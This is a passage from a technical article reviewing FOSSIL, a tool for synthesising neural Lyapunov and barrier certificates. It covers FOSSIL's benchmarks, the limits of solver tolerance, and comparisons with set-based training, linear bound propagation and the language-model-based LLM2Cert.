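| Poly2 | Stability | 11.71 s, 90% | 5.64 s, 90% |
| Barr1 | Safety | 100.17 s, 10% | 7.11 s, 100% |
| Barr3 | Safety | 101.72 s, 50% | 29.35 s, 100% |

The gains are mostly in safety. Edwards and colleagues attribute them to a better loss function, better communication between the learner and the verifier, and more efficient code. The old version's time on Barr1 comes from a single successful run.

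Barr1 is difficult partly because of the choice of template. The results in the table were obtained with five sigmoid neurons. In the final version of the framework paper, Edwards and colleagues used ten linear neurons instead. With that template, FOSSIL 1.0 succeeded in 40% of runs, taking 1.00 second on average, and Fossil 2.0 succeeded in all runs, taking 0.27 seconds on average.

The tool paper also reports 17 benchmarks for the new version, again with ten runs each. A run counted as a failure if it had not succeeded after 25 rounds, or after 100 for properties that need two functions. The table gives the success rate and the average time, with the part spent on training in brackets.

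| Property | System without inputs | System with inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.45 s (under 0.01), 100% | 0.25 s (0.02), 100% |
| Region of attraction | none | 42.27 s (0.03), 100% |
| Safety | 124.29 s (31.64), 70% | 12.31 s (2.37), 90% |
| Stable while avoid | 2.66 s (0.09), 90% | 0.19 s (0.09), 90% |
| Reach while avoid | 15.18 s (0.13), 90% | 6.58 s (3.03), 100% |
| Reach and stay while avoid | 28.82 s (0.18), 100% | 1.26 s (0.25), 100% |
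| Reach-avoid-remain | 25.34 s (6.16), 100% | 27.55 s (9.44), 100% |
| Stability, discrete time | 0.51 s (0.02), 100% | 2.66 s (0.02), 100% |
| Safety, discrete time | 0.62 s (0.54), 100% | 0.21 s (0.10), 100% |

Of the 170 runs, 163 succeeded. Checking took more than half of the average time in every benchmark except discrete-time safety without inputs. The region-of-attraction benchmark is the Lorenz system, a chaotic system, with an input added to each of its three equations. Training took a few hundredths of a second, but the slowest run took 312 seconds in total.

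FOSSIL rounds the network's coefficients before passing the function to the solver, because very small coefficients, around 10⁻⁸, can slow the solver down.

The safety benchmark with a 70% success rate has eight states, the most of any in the set. Its unsafe box lies inside the domain, so it is a more meaningful test than the eight-dimensional benchmark of 2020. But the system is still linear and the network has only linear neurons, so the certificate's boundary is again flat. Even in this simple case, checking took about 93 of the 124 seconds.

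The framework paper has a larger set of 26 benchmarks. The lowest success rate, 50%, was on a benchmark where the task is to find a region of attraction for x' = −x + 2x²y, y' = −y that contains two separate initial discs, around (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The product xy obeys (xy)' = 2xy(xy − 1), so trajectories with xy > 1 go to infinity. A single sublevel set must contain both discs and avoid the region xy > 1.

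### The pendulum

The tool paper's main case study is an inverted pendulum with friction, where x is the angle from upright and y the angular velocity:

x' = y + u₁
y' = u₂ + 19.62 sin x − 2.67y.

Edwards and colleagues asked FOSSIL for a controller that satisfies a reach-avoid-remain property. Trajectories start with both coordinates between −2 and 2 and must keep them between −3 and 3. They must reach the box from −0.1 to 0.1 and then stay in the box from −0.2 to 0.2. FOSSIL trained a linear controller and two certificate networks, and dReal proved the result. The whole run took 50 seconds. The same problem is the last reach-avoid-remain entry in the table above, where the slowest of ten runs took 106 seconds.

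This is easier than balancing a real pendulum because the system has one input for each state, and u₁ acts directly on the rate of change of the angle. On a real pendulum that rate is the angular velocity, which a motor can change only by applying a torque, represented here by u₂. The feedback u₁ = −x − y turns the first equation into x' = −x, so the angle decays to zero regardless of the velocity.

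Six of the table's nine benchmarks with inputs also have as many inputs as states. The safety benchmark with inputs is more realistic. It models a vehicle with a position and a heading, and the controller can only steer. In nine out of ten runs, FOSSIL found a nonlinear controller that keeps the vehicle out of an unsafe region and a certificate that proves it.

### Use since the release

In their 2026 journal paper, Edwards and colleagues write that FOSSIL has become a common benchmark, alongside sum-of-squares tools, for new methods of finding Lyapunov and barrier functions. They know of no other research tool for neural certificates in continuous time that has a usable interface where users can specify their own equations and templates. They have worked with researchers in universities and industry on using and extending FOSSIL, but they do not name a deployed system that relies on its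 certificates.

The journal paper describes version 2.1, which is free to use and modify under a BSD licence and comes with a packaged copy for rerunning the experiments. The largest system in the published results still has eight dimensions, and Edwards and colleagues attribute this limit to SMT solvers. They plan to adopt newer methods for verifying neural networks and to extend FOSSIL beyond deterministic systems.

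## What the proofs guarantee, where the tool fails and how newer methods compare

An accepted certificate proves one property of the user's equations on the sets the user specified. If a real pendulum has a larger mass than the one in the equations, the proof does not cover it.

Some certificates happen to leave room for such errors. Take B = x² + y² − 1 for Poly2 again, and suppose a disturbance adds an unknown velocity of size d. On the unit circle the gradient of B has length 2, so the disturbance can raise B' by at most 2d. Without the disturbance, B' is at most −3/2 there, so the system stays safe whenever d is below 3/4. But FOSSIL only requires B' < 0, so a certificate that passes may have almost no margin. Stability is more fragile, because any constant disturbance makes the velocity at the origin nonzero, and the origin is then no longer an equilibrium.

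A user who wants a safety proof for a system with an unknown constant, such as a mass, can add the constant as an extra state whose rate of change is zero. One proof then covers the constant's whole range, but the problem has one more dimension. Random noise is harder, since FOSSIL handles only deterministic systems. If the noise has no upper limit, one can usually prove only a bound on the probability of failure.

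On a bounded domain, the barrier conditions cover only trajectories that stay inside the domain until they reach the unsafe set. The theorem does not cover a trajectory that leaves the domain and comes back, because the conditions are not checked outside it. No such trajectory exists if the whole region where B ≤ 0 lies in the interior of the domain. For Poly2, that region is the unit disc, so any larger disc meets this requirement.

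Finally, a bug in the solver, or in the translator that writes its formulas, could cause FOSSIL to accept a false certificate.

### dReal's tolerance and the hole around the equilibrium

When dReal checks whether any state in a bounded domain satisfies g(x) ≥ 0, it returns either "unsatisfiable" or "delta-satisfiable". "Delta-satisfiable" means that the weaker inequality g(x) ≥ −δ has a solution, where δ is a small tolerance. The original inequality may or may not have one.

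An "unsatisfiable" result from dReal is still a proof. dReal cuts the domain into boxes and computes, for each box, an interval that contains every value g takes there. It discards a box only if the whole interval lies below zero. Rounding can widen the intervals but never narrow them, so dReal cannot discard a box that contains a real solution.

Lyapunov functions are hard to verify with dReal because V' is zero at the equilibrium and close to zero around it. However small δ is, some states near the origin satisfy V' ≥ −δ. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a comparison that Abate co-authored, reports that FOSSIL's released configuration uses δ = 10⁻⁵. For Poly2 with V = x² + y², the state (0.04, 0) gives V' = −5 × 10⁻⁶. This is negative, as required, but above −10⁻⁵, so dReal may return "delta-satisfiable" even though V is a valid Lyapunov function.

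The usual remedy is to exclude a small ball around the origin from the check. Cao and colleagues kept eight stability problems from the FOSSIL 1.0 paper for their own benchmark, and five of them originally excluded a ball of radius 0.01 or 0.1. The Lorenz system, Fossil 2.0's region-of-attraction test, also excluded a ball. Excluding a ball of radius 0.01 does not remove the state (0.04, 0). Multiplying V by 1,000 would help, because V' grows by the same factor while δ stays fixed.

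A proof with a hole gives a weaker form of stability. Consider

x' = −y + x(0.000025 − x² − y²)
y' = x + y(0.000025 − x² − y²).

For V = x² + y², the derivative is V' = 2(x² + y²)(0.000025 − x² − y²). This is negative everywhere outside the ball of radius 0.01, so V passes the check. But the origin is unstable, and every trajectory that starts elsewhere ends up circling it at a distance of 0.005.

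The proof does establish that trajectories from a suitable sublevel set reach the smallest sublevel set containing the hole and then stay there. For a round V, that set is hardly larger than the hole. For the lopsided V = x² + 2,500y² from the radius-100 example, a hole of radius 0.01 would give an ellipse that stretches to 0.5 in the x direction, though that example used Z3, which needs no hole. Some other tools cover the hole with a separate argument based on the linear approximation at the equilibrium.

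Barrier functions do not have this problem. Their derivative condition applies on the zero level, where nothing forces B' towards zero.

### Training on sets instead of samples

Solvers are also FOSSIL's bottleneck. In May 2026, Kranzlmüller and colleagues submitted for publication a method that doesn't use a solver. It computes bounds on the network over whole regions and trains the network on those bounds.

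The idea can be worked by hand for Poly2 with B = x² + y² − 1 and B' = −2x⁴ − 2y². On the square where x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the simplest upper bound on B' is 0, but the proof needs a negative bound. Splitting the square into four equal quarters solves this. In the quarter nearest the origin, B is at most −1/2, so that quarter contains no part of the zero level and needs no further check. In the other three, the upper bounds on B' are −1/8, −1/2 and −5/8. These are all negative, and the other quadrants are mirror images, so the derivative condition holds on the whole circle.

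For a network, the program pushes each region through the layers and encloses the possible outputs. It uses zonotopes, a generalisation of boxes with slanted sides, because they keep track of how coordinates vary together. The loss has three parts:

- the amount by which the lower bound of B on the unsafe set falls short of a small positive number ε;
- the amount by which the upper bound of B on the initial set exceeds zero;
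- for every piece that might contain part of the zero level, the amount by which the upper bound of B' exceeds −ε.

If the loss is zero, all three barrier conditions hold everywhere and no further check is needed, provided the bounds are true bounds. In floating-point arithmetic, this requires rounding them outwards. The loss may never reach zero, just as FOSSIL's loop may never end.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared their method with FOSSIL on 13 safety benchmarks, with ten random seeds each. Their method succeeded every time. They ran FOSSIL on a newer, more powerful processor because its dependencies would not install on their Apple laptop.

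| Benchmark (dimensions) | Set-based training | FOSSIL | FOSSIL's success rate | FOSSIL's rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Sets (2) | 0.5 s | 0.1 s | 100% | 1.1 |
| Two Barriers (2) | 0.6 s | 2.8 s | 100% | 3.6 |
| Peruffo (4) | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 100% | 4.9 |
| Peruffo (6) | 3.1 s | 12.2 s | 70% | 11.2 |
| Peruffo (8) | 1.0 s | 47.7 s | 80% | 17.4 |
| Darboux (2) | 5.2 s | 5.7 s | 90% | 8.3 |
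| Polynomial (2) | 1.4 s | 1.0 s | 100% | 2.1 |
| Lyapunov (3) | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 100% | 1.3 |
| Exponential (2) | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | 100% | 1.1 |
| Ratschan (3) | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 100% | 1.0 |
| Ratschan (5) | 0.5 s | 0.9 s | 100% | 1.0 |
| Ratschan (7) | 0.6 s | 1.0 s | 100% | 1.0 |
| Ratschan (9) | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 100% | 1.0 |

In their own figures, FOSSIL was faster on four benchmarks (Three Sets, Polynomial, Lyapunov and Exponential), although they describe it as "consistently slower". On Exponential it was about 190 times faster. The set-based method also needed tuning. It never succeeded on Exponential with a single linear layer, and in a separate test of network designs the best two-hidden-layer setting worked in 90% of runs.

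### Does FOSSIL cope with nine dimensions?

The nine-dimensional result looks like a record for FOSSIL, but the problem is much easier than its size suggests. In all four Ratschan systems, every coordinate lies between −0.3 and 0.3, x₁ grows at a rate close to 1, and x₂' = x₃. The initial states have x₁ between −0.3 and 0 and x₂ at least −0.2. The unsafe ones have x₁ between −0.2 and −0.15 and x₂ at most −0.25. Consider

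B = −x₁ − 3.2x₂ − 0.945.

On the initial set B is at most −0.005, and on the unsafe set it is at least 0.005. Its derivative B' is −x₁' − 3.2x₃. In nine dimensions x₁' is at least 0.976 and −3.2x₃ is at most 0.96, so B' is at most −0.016. The same flat boundary works in three, five, seven and nine dimensions and doesn't depend on any coordinate after x₂. The proof doesn't involve the sines in the equations either, so it is unsurprising that FOSSIL's first candidate passed every time.

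The Peruffo systems, which are linear, also have flat certificates. Every benchmark in the table with more than three dimensions therefore has a flat certificate, so the table gives no evidence of how either method performs on curved boundaries in high dimensions.

Ren and Zhao (2026) provide better evidence on that in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*. They generated 1,000 polynomial systems by choosing a polynomial B at random and building equations along whose solutions B cannot increase. They gave Fossil 2.0 ten settings per system and counted a success if any worked. They compared it with a small language model they had trained to write a polynomial barrier function directly.

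| Dimensions | Fossil 2.0 | Average time | Language model | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.2% | 1.3 s | 81.6% | 0.5 s |
| 3 | 73.9% | 4.1 s | 61.6% | 1.1 s |
| 4 | 41.7% | 16.8 s | 50.8% | 1.7 s |
| 5 | 24.3% | 35.0 s | 50.0% | 4.0 s |

The comparison favours the language model because its 100,000 training examples came from the same generator as the test. Ren and Zhao also checked its output with a floating-point sum-of-squares solver, which is a weaker standard than FOSSIL's. But neither explains why FOSSIL's success rate fell from 95% to 24% as the number of dimensions rose from two to five.

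### Linear bounds for control barrier functions

Abate's group has been working on the same bottleneck. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, including Abate, 2025) replaces the solver with linear bounds. The method checks a finished network, however it was trained.

They treat systems of the form x' = f(x) + g(x)u, with limits on each input. Wherever B(x) ≤ 0, some permitted input must achieve

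B' ≤ −αB,

where α is a positive number. B may rise inside the safe region, but only slowly as it nears zero. This avoids the flaw in the old condition B' ≤ 0 on the zero level. In the earlier counterexample, x' = 1 and B = x³, the new condition would require 3x² ≤ −αx³, which fails for every x between −3/α and 0.

B' is linear in u, so its lowest value always occurs at one of the limits of u, and the best input can be found without a search. In the variant of Poly2 with y' = u and u between −√2 and √2, the term 2yu can go as low as −2√2|y|. This handles the "some input exists" condition that Fossil 2.0 avoids.

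The rest of the method bounds everything nonlinear above and below by linear functions on a small region. For example, when x is between 1/2 and 1, x² is between 1.5x − 0.5625 and 1.5x − 0.5. The gap between these bounds is 1/16, and halving the interval cuts the gap to a quarter. Linear bound propagation carries such bounds through the network layer by layer, and earlier researchers had already used it to bound a network's output.

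A barrier function also requires bounds on the gradient, which is a product of one matrix per layer. A product of two varying quantities a and b is not linear, but if a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, so

ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀.

The right-hand side is linear in a and b. Vertovec and colleagues apply this McCormick relaxation from the last layer back to the first. They bound f and g with first-order Taylor expansions that include a guaranteed error term, and combine all the bounds into a linear condition that implies the original condition.

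The program divides the state space into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions). If the linear condition fails on one, either the network is wrong there or the bounds are too loose, so the program splits the simplex and checks the condition on each piece. A graphics processor can check many simplices at once.

In their experiments, Vertovec and colleagues verified larger networks than SMT-based methods could. Their method splits the state space into simplices and accepts smooth activations such as tanh, whereas earlier methods that used this kind of split only worked for ReLU networks. The number of simplices can still grow exponentially with the dimension of the state space, so the method mainly helps with larger networks.

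### LLM2Cert and the strict recheck

The harshest test of FOSSIL so far is by Cao and colleagues (October 2026). They assembled DynaCertBench, a set of 105 problems covering stability, regions of attraction, safety and sets that trajectories never leave. Eighty come from earlier work, 11 are harder versions of existing problems and 14 are new.

Their own system, LLM2Cert, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to propose a certificate as an explicit formula, with a controller if the problem needs one. After a quick test on samples, LLM2Cert sends each condition either to SMT solvers or to Lean, a proof assistant. Conditions that the solvers cannot settle also go to Lean, where the language model writes a proof and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Failures go back to the language model. LLM2Cert solved 81 of the 105 problems.

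| Method | Problems supported | Solved under its own conditions | Passed the strict recheck | Solved by LLM2Cert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil 2.0 | 49 | 8 | 5 | 38 |
| Linear bound propagation | 8 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

In the strict recheck, Cao and colleagues tested each certificate that a method had accepted against the original conditions, without excluding a region around the origin, and counted a "delta-satisfiable" answer as a failure. Their totals imply that all three of FOSSIL's failures were "delta-satisfiable" answers. Those certificates may still be correct, because the Poly2 calculation shows that a correct Lyapunov function can get this answer.

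The recheck was also stricter than LLM2Cert's own procedure. FOSSIL's certificates had to pass with SMT solvers alone, while LLM2Cert could use Lean when a solver was stuck. SMT solvers alone could verify only 59 of LLM2Cert's 81 final certificates, even with 15 minutes per condition.

Used alone, Lean verified 34 of the 40 certificates for systems with sines, exponentials and other non-polynomial terms, while SMT solvers verified only 18. The solvers verified all 41 of the polynomial certificates, and Lean verified 30. Lean took minutes where the solvers took seconds.

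One of the problems shows why. Its equations are

x' = y + u₁
y' = −0.3x − 0.2(1 + cos x)y − 0.1x³ + u₂,

on the whole plane, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The language model proposed u₁ = −x/(1 + x²), u₂ = −y/(1 + y²) and, in the sign convention used here, B = x² + y² − 1. Z3 cannot handle the cosine, and dReal requires a bounded domain. CVC5 accepted the question and ran out of time.

The derivative is

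B' = −2x²/(1 + x²) − 2y²/(1 + y²) + (1.4 − 0.2x²)xy − 0.4(1 + cos x)y².

On the unit circle, 1 + x² and 1 + y² are at most 2, so the first two terms add up to at most −1. The third is at most 0.7, because xy never exceeds 1/2. The last is never positive, because a cosine is never below −1. Together, these bounds give B' ≤ −0.3. Lean accepted this argument on the language model's third attempt. The proof uses a single known fact about cosines and doesn't have to exclude every state on the circle, as a solver does.

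LLM2Cert succeeded on 66 of the 80 problems from earlier work but only 8 of the 14 new ones. The new problems are harder, with five to ten dimensions, but the language model's training data may also have included some of the older systems and their certificates.

### Why FOSSIL's scores differ so much

FOSSIL succeeded in at least 70% of runs on every benchmark in the set-based study by Kranzlmüller and colleagues, but on 8 of 49 problems in the study by Cao and colleagues. The choice of problems explains part of the gap. Kranzlmüller and colleagues used only safety problems on bounded domains, and seven of their 13 come from two families. Cao and colleagues started from 233 published entries, merged duplicates and close relatives, and removed systems whose extra dimensions were just padding or whose controllers cancelled the nonlinear terms. This left 7 of the 29 entries with five or more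 dimensions. Under those rules, the four Ratschan systems would probably count as one.

Many of the remaining problems also have unbounded domains, including all 32 from BarrierBench, an earlier collection of safety problems. FOSSIL trains on samples from the domain, and dReal cannot search an unbounded one. The paper does not report how many of FOSSIL's 49 had unbounded domains.

Time limits are an unlikely explanation. Each method had 40 minutes per problem, and FOSSIL's average times in the other two studies were all under a minute.

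Settings probably matter more. Seventeen of the problems in DynaCertBench come from FOSSIL's two tool papers, which had already reported certificates for them, in some cases with a hole around the origin. If all 17 were among the 49, FOSSIL failed on at least nine of them, even under its own conditions. Its developers had chosen a network for each system, and that choice can make a large difference, as it did on Barr1. Cao and colleagues give the solver tolerance they used for FOSSIL but not the networks. Kranzlmüller and colleagues do not list the networks either. They must have raised FOSSIL's default limit of ten rounds, since it averaged 17.4 rounds on the eight-dimensional system.
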